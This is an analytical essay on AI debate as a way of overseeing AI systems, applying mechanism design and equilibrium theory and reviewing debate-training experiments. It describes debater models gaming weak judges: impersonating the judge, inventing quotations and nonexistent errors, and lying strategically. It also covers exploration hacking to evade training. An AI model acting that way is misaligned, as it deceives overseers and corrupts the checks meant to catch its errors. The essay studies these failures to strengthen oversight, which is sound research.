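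In outline, each player first states their own preferences. With a small probability, one player's statement alone selects the outcome from a set of options, and telling the truth gets that player the best option in that set. This random selection causes the wrong outcomes, but it also gives every player a strict reason to tell the truth in their opening statement. The players then describe everybody's preferences many times, and each round of descriptions controls an equal share of the remaining probability. Whoever first departs from the opening statements pays a fine.

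If a player could gain at most 4 by changing the whole outcome and there are 400 rounds, a lie in one round gains at most 0.01, so a fine of 0.02 is enough to stop anyone from lying in round one. Once nobody lies there, nobody wants to be the first to lie in round two, and so on to the end. If all but one player agree, the outcome follows the majority, so a lone liar gains nothing. A tiny charge for each lie settles the remaining ties. Every step relies on a strict gain, so the reasoning still holds when doubt is small enough.

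The usual objection also applied to the altered pricing rule. As Eccles and Wegner describe it, the designer must commit to occasionally carrying out an outcome that everyone knows is inefficient and that the players would want to renegotiate.

Adding rounds allows a smaller fine but requires players to trust each other's reasoning through more steps. Aghion and colleagues summarise two laboratory studies that found this difficulty. Sefton and Yavas (1996) compared sequential versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages. The 4-stage version performed best, even though only the 8- and 12-stage versions gave players the right incentives. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) concluded that people carry out only a limited number of these reasoning steps.

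Later work has reduced some of these drawbacks. *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) shows that a finite mechanism can implement any Maskin-monotonic rule exactly and withstand small doubts if lotteries and payments are available off the equilibrium path. No wrong outcomes or fines occur in equilibrium. Non-monotonic rules such as the original price still need an approximation or a restriction on the doubts.

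All of these mechanisms assume that the players already know the facts, or very nearly know them. In *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, Pei and Strulovici (2025) design mechanisms for players who find it costly to learn the facts and who may, with a small probability, have preferences the designer didn't foresee.

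## Whether the fragility carries over to debate

In the Moore–Repullo mechanism, the buyer's preferences depend on the facts, so his choice after a challenge reveals them. A debater, however, wants to win whatever the facts are, so the verdict in a debate can depend on the truth only through the judge's check. As long as that check is exact and the debaters care only about winning, small doubts can't damage the verdict much.

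Aghion and colleagues published their paper six years before the first paper on AI debate, and the debate papers discussed so far don't appear to make the comparison. This section's argument combines results from the two fields and isn't a published result.

### Why talk alone cannot settle a debate

Suppose a protocol assigns Alice to argue that a piece of code is safe and Bob to argue that it isn't, and the winner depends only on what they say. The moves and payoffs are then the same whether the code is safe or not. Any pair of strategies that is an equilibrium when the code is safe is also an equilibrium when it is unsafe, and leads to the same verdict. Refinements such as subgame perfection don't help, because they select the same equilibria in both cases.

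Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give the example of a personal injury trial. The judge wants the defendant to pay exactly the damage he caused. Whatever the damage, the plaintiff prefers a larger payment and the defendant a smaller one. So without evidence, the equilibrium outcomes can't depend on the damage.

The same problem shows up in Maskin's monotonicity condition. When the code changes from safe to unsafe, no outcome falls in either debater's ranking, so a monotonic rule would have to give the same verdict in both cases. The rule "Alice wins if the code is safe" gives different verdicts, so it isn't monotonic.

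The fragility theorem is about mechanisms that work when everyone is certain of the facts and stop working under slight doubt. A debate that consists only of talk doesn't work even under certainty, so the theorem isn't especially bad news for it.

### What the judge's check contributes

In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) study players who can submit evidence along with their messages. Submitting a piece of evidence may cost a player nothing in some states of the world and something in others. Hard evidence is free for a player who has it and prohibitively expensive for one who doesn't. The designer can reward players for submitting evidence but can't force them to.

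Their condition, evidence monotonicity, adapts Maskin's. Let f(θ) be the outcome that the rule selects in state θ, and let Uᵢ(a, e, θ) be player i's payoff from outcome a after submitting evidence e. The rule is evidence-monotonic if one can choose a costless piece of evidence eᵢ*(θ) for each player in each state, such that f(θ) = f(θ′) whenever, for every player i, outcome a and piece of evidence e′,

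Uᵢ(f(θ), eᵢ*(θ), θ) ≥ Uᵢ(a, e′, θ) implies Uᵢ(f(θ), eᵢ*(θ), θ′) ≥ Uᵢ(a, e′, θ′).

Kartik and Tercieux prove that a mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium, without anyone submitting costly evidence in equilibrium, only if the rule meets a certain condition. Whenever the rule selects different outcomes in two states, the change of state must reverse some player's preference between two combinations of outcome and evidence.

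The debate about the code meets this condition if Bob can point to a bug exactly when there is one. The judge's check makes this hard evidence, because a line of code that works will pass the test. Let Bob's assigned evidence be the bug when the code is unsafe and silence when it is safe. When the code is safe, he prefers losing silently to winning by showing a bug, which he can't do. When it is unsafe, winning by showing the bug is his best outcome. His preference between these two outcomes reverses in both directions, so the verdict can differ between the two states.

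Alice doesn't need evidence of her own, and she would have trouble finding it. Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate this with a person who may or may not play the piano. A pianist can prove the ability by playing a piece, but someone who can't play can only make random noises, which a pianist could also make. Similarly, Bob can show that a bug exists, but no single test shows that there are none.

When the protocol assigns the sides, Bob has to produce the bug every time the code is unsafe. If Alice chooses her own answer and Bob can refute a wrong answer of either kind, the threat of refutation is enough to make her answer correctly, and nobody tests anything. This resembles the Moore–Repullo mechanism, where nobody challenges in equilibrium. But Bob's threat depends on what he could show the judge, while the seller's depends on what the buyer would believe after a challenge.

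Kartik and Tercieux also prove that evidence monotonicity is sufficient with three or more players, if for every outcome at least two of them would prefer a different one. A two-player debate doesn't meet this condition, because the winner has the outcome they most prefer. Ben-Porath and Lipman's result for two players assumes that the designer can threaten large payments on top of the outcome. The proof for perfect debaters doesn't depend on either theorem, since it shows directly that the verdict is right.

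The two papers do help show the limits of evidence. One of Ben-Porath and Lipman's results assumes that players can present all their evidence, with no effective limit on time or effort, but debate is for cases where the judge has very little time. If Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her and the judge can check only one, a failed check shows she was wrong about that paper, but not that her claim about the majority is false.

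Forged evidence is another problem for debate. Ben-Porath and Lipman's results hold even if players can forge evidence, as long as forging lowers the forger's payoff, however slightly. In a debate with a fixed prize, a slight reduction isn't enough to deter forgery. If a misleading demonstration lowers Bob's payoff by 0.01 but turns a loss into a win, he will present it.

Kartik and Tercieux find that, under the same conditions on the players and outcomes, a designer can implement any rule if at least one player in each state has even a slight aversion to misreporting the state. Such an aversion would help in debate too, because a losing debater who gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth would then prefer the truth. However, developers can't easily add a matching penalty to the reward, because they would have to know which statements were lies.

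### Why small doubts leave the verdict alone

The Moore–Repullo mechanism has bad Nash equilibria. Subgame perfection rules them out, but small doubts make them possible again. In a finite debate with an exact check, perfect debaters reach the right verdict in every Nash equilibrium, so there are no bad ones. This matters because, as Aghion and colleagues explain, a small change in the probabilities in a finite mechanism changes expected payoffs only slightly. Every Nash equilibrium of the new game, including every sequential equilibrium, is therefore close to a Nash equilibrium of the old game.

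Small doubts also destroyed the truthful equilibrium in the buyer-seller example, because a failed challenge was expensive and the seller trusted an honest buyer too much to risk one. Bob has no such reason to hold back, because he gets −1 whether he lets Alice's claim stand or challenges a true claim. Even if he is 99.5% sure that she is right, challenging gives him a 0.5% chance of winning, and he can't win by staying silent. He would be indifferent if he were certain that Alice was right, so a little doubt makes him more willing to challenge.

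The final stage is different too. In the equilibrium where everyone says "low", the outcome depends on what the buyer thinks the item is worth, and an unexpected challenge can change his mind. A debate ends with a test of a fact, such as whether 7 is prime, and the result doesn't depend on what Alice concluded from Bob's challenge.

These arguments apply only to the verdict. Small doubts can still change which false claims a losing debater makes and what the debaters would say at points that play never reaches.

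### How far doubt can move the result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate as a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies and payoffs between −1 and 1. For such games, one can calculate a limit on the effect of doubt.

The total variation distance δ measures how much doubt changes the joint probability distribution of the facts and the debaters' signals. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the case with doubt and the case with certainty, where the signals are always right. If at least one debater gets a wrong signal 1% of the time and nothing else changes, δ is 1%.

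If both debaters' strategies stay fixed, changing the distribution shifts at most δ of the probability. At worst for Alice, all of it moves from cases where she gets 1 to cases where she gets −1, so her expected payoff changes by at most 2δ.

The value v of a zero-sum game is the highest expected payoff that Alice can guarantee herself, and also the lowest to which Bob can hold her. The strategy that guarantees her v under certainty still guarantees at least v − 2δ under doubt. Bob's best strategy under certainty still holds her to at most v + 2δ. The new value v′ must therefore satisfy

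|v′ − v| ≤ 2δ.

Alice gets exactly the value in every Nash equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game, so this limit applies to all of them.

In a debate where Alice chooses her answer, one more step shows that a stable payoff also limits how often she answers wrongly. Under certainty she always wins, so v = 1. With doubt she gets at least 1 − 2δ in equilibrium, so Bob wins at most a share δ of the debates. Let q be the share of debates in which she answers wrongly. Bob could treat his signals as facts and attack every answer they contradict. He would then win at least whenever her answer was wrong and the signals were right, which is at least a share q − δ of the debates. Since he can't gain by departing from his equilibrium strategy, q − δ is at most δ. Alice therefore answers wrongly in at most a share 2δ of the debates, or 2% if signals are wrong 1% of the time.

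In the buyer-seller game, by contrast, an arbitrarily small doubt can raise the profit of a buyer with a high signal from 0 to about 4. The players' interests are not fully opposed in that game, so different Nash equilibria can have different payoffs, and doubt can make a much worse one possible.

*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) shows how large the jump can be when players have common interests. In its example, two players each choose between two actions, and there are two equally likely states. Both players want their actions to match in one state and to differ in the other. With no information about the state, each expects a payoff of 1/2 whatever they do.

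Morris and Ui then add a rare third state in which one player has a clearly best action, and give the players slightly different hints about the state. The player who knows that the rare state has occurred has only one sensible choice. This determines the best choice for the other player after the nearest hint, which determines the next, and so on through all the hints. The resulting choices suit the state almost every time. As the third state becomes ever rarer, the expected payoff approaches 1 instead of returning to 1/2. (The new game is close to the old one in what each player believes, which is a different measure of closeness from total variation.)

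### Paying debaters to concede

The rewards in actual training may not be exactly zero-sum. A developer might give debaters a bonus for conceding, to discourage false rebuttals or keep debates short. Alice might also benefit from a particular answer, for example because users rate an assistant higher when it says its work is finished. Together, these two rewards bring back part of the problem with the Moore–Repullo mechanism. The following hypothetical model illustrates this.

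Alice says whether a piece of code is safe, and both answers are equally likely to be right. If she says "no", nobody uses the code, she gets 1 and the game ends. If she says "yes", Bob can concede or challenge her, and a challenge leads to an exact check. Conceding earns Bob a bonus of c compared with losing, and Alice gets an extra b if her "yes" stands:

| After Alice says "yes" | Alice | Bob |
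|---|---|---|
| Bob concedes | 1 + b | −1 + c |
| Bob challenges, code is safe | 1 + b | −1 |
| Bob challenges, code is unsafe | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Alice knows the answer and Bob has a signal that is wrong with a small probability ε. If Alice always told the truth, Bob would conclude that his signal was wrong whenever it contradicted her "yes". He would expect −1 from challenging and −1 + c from conceding, so he would concede. Alice could then say "yes" about unsafe code and get 1 + b instead of 1. So there is no equilibrium in which she always tells the truth. The buyer-seller example failed in the same way, because the seller accepted a "low" from a buyer she trusted.

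In equilibrium, Alice lies just often enough to make Bob indifferent. If p is the probability that her "yes" is false given his contrary signal, a challenge earns him p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This equals −1 + c when p = c/2. Let λ be the share of unsafe code that Alice calls safe. When Bob's signal contradicts a "yes", the odds that she is lying are λ(1 − ε) to ε. At p = c/2, these odds must equal c to 2 − c, so

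λ = [ε/(1 − ε)] × c/(2 − c) ≈ εc/(2 − c).

Bob in turn has to make Alice indifferent. If he challenges a lie with probability s, lying earns her (1 − s)(1 + b) − s, and telling the truth earns her 1. These are equal when s = b/(2 + b). (Since his signal occasionally supports the lie, he has to challenge very slightly more often than this when it doesn't.)

With ε = 0.01 and c = b = 0.2, Alice calls unsafe code safe about once in 900 times. When Bob's signal contradicts her "yes", he challenges about once in 11 times. Ten out of 11 lies therefore succeed, but because lies are rare, the final answer is wrong in only about one debate in 2,000.

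As in the inspection game, each player's behaviour depends on the other's rewards. A larger bonus for Bob makes Alice lie more:

| Bonus for conceding, c | Unsafe code that Alice calls safe |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 1.8 | 9.1% |

Reducing Alice's benefit b while keeping it above zero makes Bob challenge less, so more of her lies succeed, and it doesn't make her lie less.

If Alice can also be wrong, a very small bonus does no harm. Suppose she is mistaken one time in 10,000 and Bob one time in 100. When his signal contradicts an honest "yes", there is about a 1% chance that her signal is the wrong one. A bonus below about 0.02 is too small to make him give up that chance.

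When Alice knows the answer, the equilibrium with rare lies is the only one in this model, so Alice can't always say "yes" while Bob always concedes. If they did, Bob would be 99% sure she was wrong whenever his signal contradicted her, and the check would almost always prove him right. When concessions are rewarded, complete truthfulness fails again, but the equilibrium in which everyone lies doesn't return.

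The earlier limit on wrong answers extends to debates that are only approximately zero-sum. If side payments change each debater's payoff by at most κ, a debater will give up at most 2κ of the zero-sum payoff to collect them. With this allowance, the same argument shows that Alice answers wrongly in at most 2δ + 2κ of the debates. With bonuses of 0.2, the limit is a useless 42%, far above the actual rate in the example, but it falls to 4% with bonuses of 0.01.

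The developer could also restore honesty by not letting Bob concede in a randomly chosen 1 in 11 debates, or slightly more. Bob would have to challenge in those debates, and the check would expose any lie. Alice mustn't know in advance which debates these are. Even if Bob conceded every time he was allowed to, lying would earn her no more than telling the truth.

### When the judge infers the truth from the moves

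The model assumes that a challenge leads to a test. In some versions of debate, the judge can instead draw conclusions from the debaters' choices. In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah describes a judge who, when a debater concedes, takes it on faith that the last argument has no good rebuttal, because the debaters have presumably looked for one.

That inference is reasonable if Bob would have objected to a false claim. But suppose the judge never tests anything and only tries to guess correctly, starting from a 51% probability that the code is safe. Alice says "yes" every time, and Bob concedes every time to collect his bonus. His concession gives the judge no information, so the judge stays at 51% and accepts the answer, which is wrong in 49% of the debates.

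Bob doesn't gain by challenging if the judge interprets a challenge as a mistake by a Bob who knew the code was safe, because the judge would then rule for Alice and Bob would lose his bonus. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief because mistaken challenges may be far more common from a Bob who thinks the code is safe. The same reasoning allowed the equilibrium where every item sold for 10.

Here the bad equilibrium can hold even when both debaters know for certain that the code is unsafe, because the judge's ignorance is enough to sustain it. A real test, even a slightly unreliable one, would break this equilibrium. If the test gave the wrong result one time in ten, a Bob who knew the code was unsafe would still win nine challenges out of ten, so he would have a strong incentive to challenge.

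A similar problem arises when another AI system's report replaces the check. Suppose a third system decides disputed cases, and its reward depends on whether it agrees with a fourth. Everyone's payoff again depends only on what the systems say, so there is an equilibrium in which they all call the code safe, whether or not it is.

The last word might instead go to someone whose preferences depend on the facts, such as a customer deciding whether to buy the code. This could work under certainty, as the buyer's choice does in the Moore–Repullo mechanism. But if the mechanism has finitely many moves and implements a rule that isn't Maskin monotonic for the people involved, the fragility theorem applies, and some arbitrarily small doubts will create a bad equilibrium.

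In practice, it can be hard to tell a test from a report. A human judge who looks up which library version a server is running performs a test, while one who reads an AI system's summary of the server's settings relies on another report.

### How small the doubts have to be

The limit of 2δ is reassuring only if δ is small, and δ has to cover every signal that could affect the result. Suppose a debate covers a million claims, and each debater's signal about each claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Each debater then has about a 63% chance of receiving at least one wrong signal, so the limit is uninformative. If the conclusion depends on every claim, a single error can change the result.

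The rewards for honesty can also be tiny. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d rounds of splitting. Their equilibrium theorem therefore allows very few failures. It guarantees that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now the target error. For this guarantee to hold, Alice may lack the answers to the sub-claims on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, and her argument may be unstable on at most the same fraction. Each debater's payoff must also be within about ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the best available.

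With ρ = 4 and d = 10, ρᵈ⁺¹ is about 4.2 million. The table shows the share of failures that the theorem tolerates for ε = 1%, which corresponds to more than 95% correct answers:

| Rounds of splitting | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 25,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 409,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 204,800 | 1 in 419 million |
| 20 | 1 in 210 million | 1 in 440 trillion |

Doubt can affect Alice's payoff by up to 2δ. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, a δ of about one in 8.4 million could therefore cost her as much as her entire guaranteed reward for honesty. Her payoff still changes smoothly as doubt increases, without the sudden jump in the Moore–Repullo mechanism. But the incentive to be honest is so weak that a doubt most people would consider negligible could outweigh it. (The theorem gives conditions that are sufficient for success, so a debate that doesn't meet them may still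 work.)

The lottery protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has a similar problem if the judge makes mistakes. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer is about one in a million per run, so catching it with 99% probability may take about 4.8 million runs. The theorem assumes the judge's check is exact, so an honest Alice passes every run. But if the judge wrongly fails one true claim in 1,000, she can expect to fail about 4,800 of them. A developer who rejects an answer after a single failed check would then reject her correct answer too. Comparing failure rates wouldn't help much, because hers would be 0.1% and a liar's might be only 0.1001%.

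Fewer levels make both protocols much more tolerant of errors. A tree with a million claims at the bottom has 20 levels if each claim splits into two, but only three if each splits into 100. At ρ = 4, three levels would raise the lottery's guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer to one in 64 per run. Alice would need arguments in which 100 pieces of evidence support each claim and no small group of them is decisive. In prover-estimator debate, Bob would also need far too much computation to handle splits that wide.

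## What training on played debates teaches about unplayed ones

A subgame-perfect debater has a best reply at every point in the game, including points that nobody ever reaches. Training rewards a model only for the debates it actually plays. This can also change its replies at unreached points, because the same weights produce all its replies. Its replies there may turn out to be sensible, but the rewards don't guarantee it.

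### A belief that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium for players who learn only from experience. Each player replies optimally to their beliefs about the others, but those beliefs need to be correct only along the path that play actually takes. Beliefs about other points can stay wrong indefinitely, because the players never see anything that contradicts them. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such errors "superstitions".

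Suppose Bob reviews code that Alice says is safe. As in the earlier model with a bonus for conceding, he gets 1 if he challenges her and wins, −1 if he challenges and loses, and −0.8 if he concedes. He can see that the code is unsafe, but he believes the judge always sides with Alice, so he concedes every time. Alice correctly expects this and calls all code safe. Bob never learns that the judge would uphold every justified challenge, because he never makes one.

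This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because Bob could raise his payoff from −0.8 to 1 by challenging. Without the bonus, he would expect to lose either way, so he might still concede. The proof that perfect debaters reach the right verdict in every Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't apply to him.

A false belief about Alice alone wouldn't have this effect. If Bob knows that the check is exact and that he can find the bug, he expects to win whatever Alice says next. He has to be wrong about the judge or about his own ability. (This follows from the definitions, as do the numbers below.)

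He could pick up such a belief early in training. Suppose he still finds the bug in only 20% of his challenges. He then gets −0.6 on average from a challenge, which is better than conceding, as it would be at any success rate above 10%. He estimates that rate from his own record, adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to give himself a starting estimate. After nine straight losses his estimate is 1/11, or about 9%, and he stops challenging. This happens in about 13% of such cases, and Bob then also misses the practice that would have made him better. A language model doesn't keep such a tally, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect by making an action so unlikely that the model no longer tries it.

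*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows the possible errors by letting players use what they know about each other's payoffs. If Bob knew that the judge gained by ruling correctly, he would have a reason to doubt his superstition.

### Could lies come back?

Even a competent Bob might lose his skill. Once he catches most lies, Alice learns to stop telling them. If each training step contains 1,000 debates and her rate of lying falls from 20% to 0.1%, Bob has one lie per step to practise on instead of 200. Training keeps changing his weights for other reasons, and his ability to spot lies may fade. Alice's rare lies then start to succeed, and training reinforces them until Bob relearns what he forgot. (In the inspection game Bob could catch Alice but sometimes chose not to look, whereas here he no longer knows how.)

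The most informative experiment on this so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

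The first step of the cycle has some support. In one variant, the prompt told Alice to give wrong final answers, but training overrode that instruction and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But the same thing happened when she trained without Bob, so the judge's votes alone may have been enough to override it.

Nobody has yet observed the later steps in debate training. Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob from each stage play opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the run and Alice after about 40%, with no clear cycles. But Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 75%, so Bob still had plenty of errors to practise on. The opponents also came from stages only 5% of the run apart, so a slow decline could have gone unnoticed. A more direct test would check whether a late Bob still catches the wrong solutions that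 an early Bob caught.

Bob didn't develop an unfounded reluctance to challenge either. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He had little reason to concede, because he got no bonus for it and gained from every vote against Alice.

### Putting neglected positions back into play

A developer can require Bob to challenge in some randomly chosen debates, and he would soon learn that the judge upholds justified challenges. Planted errors give him something to find when Alice has stopped lying. The judge can also randomly check claims that Bob doesn't challenge, but only claims that a debater has made.

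The amount of sampling depends on how often debates reach the neglected branch. If each debate reaches it with probability p, then n debates all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one visit takes about 3/p debates. One visit teaches very little, though. To estimate how often challenges succeed there to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, one needs up to 384 visits, or 384/p debates on average:

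| Chance of reaching the branch | Debates for a 95% chance of one visit | Average debates for 384 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 7,680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 384 million |

The first row corresponds to making Bob challenge in 5% of debates. Three successive moves, each with a 1% chance, are enough to produce the last row.

With language models, a developer can also write the opening of a transcript and start the debate from there. In the toy debate about primes up to 20, one could write the false total of nine as Alice's claim and let her continue. Then 384 debates give 384 visits to that position. But someone has to think of the position first, and a model may respond differently to a transcript it would never have produced than to one of its own.

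Kenton and colleagues used a milder version of this method. For each problem, they picked a turn at random, played the debate up to that turn once, then sampled several alternatives for it and trained only on those. This trains the model on every turn, but the earlier turns still come from the current model, so positions it avoids remain rare.

More exploration doesn't necessarily make the debaters more honest. Adding random moves for both debaters can encourage a losing Alice to insist on her lie, because she earns more by insisting when Bob drops challenges at random, as under trembling-hand perfection. Forcing Bob to challenge avoids this.

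### Learning in a game too large to list

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers some theory on how players could learn to play a game with as many moves as a language has sentences. It measures learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always choosing the single best action in hindsight. If both players' average regret goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

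Let N be the number of possible actions. Because there are too many to check one by one, the paper assumes that each player can consult an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play. In the worst case, no efficient method that relies on exact best replies can avoid regret of order √N. If the oracle instead adds random noise to each action's score before choosing, regret over T rounds can be as low as order √(T log N). For statements 1,000 bits long, √N is about 10¹⁵⁰. With the noisy oracle, about seven million rounds bring the average regret down to 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

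Without the noise, a player would always pick the best reply to past play, which would make it predictable. The noise also makes the player sometimes try less favoured actions. But the oracle has to score every action, including ones that nobody has tried, and ordinary training doesn't provide those scores. If Bob has never challenged, the data don't contain the payoff from challenging. The guarantee also concerns average payoffs, so even with a perfect oracle it leads to Nash equilibrium, which doesn't restrict play at points the debate never reaches.

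(The paper includes a small test with GPT-3.5, without any training. Adding noise to the judge's feedback and to the debaters' choice of words increased the share of correct verdicts on 100 reading questions.)

### What the safety-case sketch assumes

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues needs more than good average play. Its first main claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy. The argument for this has three parts:

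- Some pair of models with realistic computing power achieves such an equilibrium.
- Training has settled into a local equilibrium, as shown by diminishing returns and outputs that look reasonable.
- This local equilibrium is approximately global.

A proof about the protocol would support the first part. The evidence for the second part could look the same in the self-confirming equilibrium described above. There, rewards are flat because Bob has given up, and Alice's answers may look fine to anyone who can't check them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third part.

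Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little supports it. They point out that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium in Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate isn't one of those. Training might also need unrealistically large argument trees to turn a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments. They also have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

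Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main danger, though they call this "mostly a hunch". In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. Bob might hold back his best counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to provide one, which Buhl and colleagues call "a major gap".

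One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The test would fail with the superstitious Bob, because he would keep conceding and her reward would stay high. Forcing him to challenge during the test would fix that, but a Bob who wanted to hide his ability could challenge badly on purpose.

The sketch also relies on continued training after deployment. Debates evaluate each of the agent's answers and actions, and developers update the model at regular intervals. Suppose one decision can do at most R damage and updates come every k decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, could stay within a constant multiple of Rk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this bound only tenfold. Positions that come up in deployment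 become played positions only after the agent has acted in them, so the sketch covers only settings where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster.

The failed attempt by Guan and Hou to train small models in prover-estimator debate is a mild warning about the first claim.

### Winning with false criticism

Larger models do learn from debate, but they also learn to lie. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The proposals' accuracy rose during training and ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on the right answers.

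In debates with a rebuttal and a final reply, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution looked correct, waited for the proposer's rebuttal, and then called the solution incorrect in its final turn. The proposer could not answer that last claim, so the proof for perfect debaters doesn't cover it.

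The results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues present them as an illustration. At their settings, a run of 100 steps contains 51,200 debates and costs about $250. Such a run has a 95% chance of reaching a branch that comes up once in 17,000 debates, but would reach it only about three times on average.

Kenton and colleagues had better results with stronger models and limits of 50 to 150 words on Bob's criticism. Without a word limit, Bob won on almost all problems by writing at length. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without Bob, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for right answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued. Without Bob, it declined as Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. She did this in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training, and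 in nearly all of them by 60%. (The two-point difference comes from three runs without Bob and four with him, and the researchers say that their statistics overstate how certain it is.)

Training didn't make Bob's statements reliable. He was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, but his reward trained him to find fault with them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice or falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal improved the verdicts and her accuracy, but Bob's false criticism continued. In another variant with the weakened judge, the researchers prompted Bob to mislead it. Training never stopped him from claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, although Alice's accuracy still rose.

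It is unclear how much it helps to train Bob. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found no measurable difference between optimising both debaters and optimising only the proposer. But they approximated training by generating many responses and selecting the best, which can't find responses the original model would almost never give. If Bob's useful replies are that rare, this method would miss much of the benefit of training him.

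Bob's skill compared with the judge's also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on five combinations of models and tasks, without any training. Debate improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three combinations and didn't help in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at making this distinction and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. So if rare lies did cause Bob's skill to fade, his objections could become useless well before he stopped making them.

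### Counting the lies that nobody challenged

No published debate-training experiment appears to count the false statements that went unchallenged. Earlier work such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, focused on the judge's verdicts. Newer studies also measure the accuracy of the proposed answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) tracks how individual models change their answers during a debate as well, and describes a case in which more of the five models gave a wrong answer after the debate than before it. None of these measures shows how many of the supporting statements were false. Kenton and colleagues note that Alice can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and their judge rules only on the answer.

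Researchers could randomly sample unchallenged statements from finished debates and check each one. Mathematics would be a convenient place to start, because people or software can check many individual steps. If 300 randomly chosen statements all turned out to be true, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unchallenged statements in those debates were false.

Claims that the played debates don't reach need a separate test. One could insert a false step into Alice's solution, have Bob point it out, and record whether she admits the error or defends it. Repeating this at different stages of Alice's training would show whether she becomes more or less likely to defend false steps as she gets better at the game.
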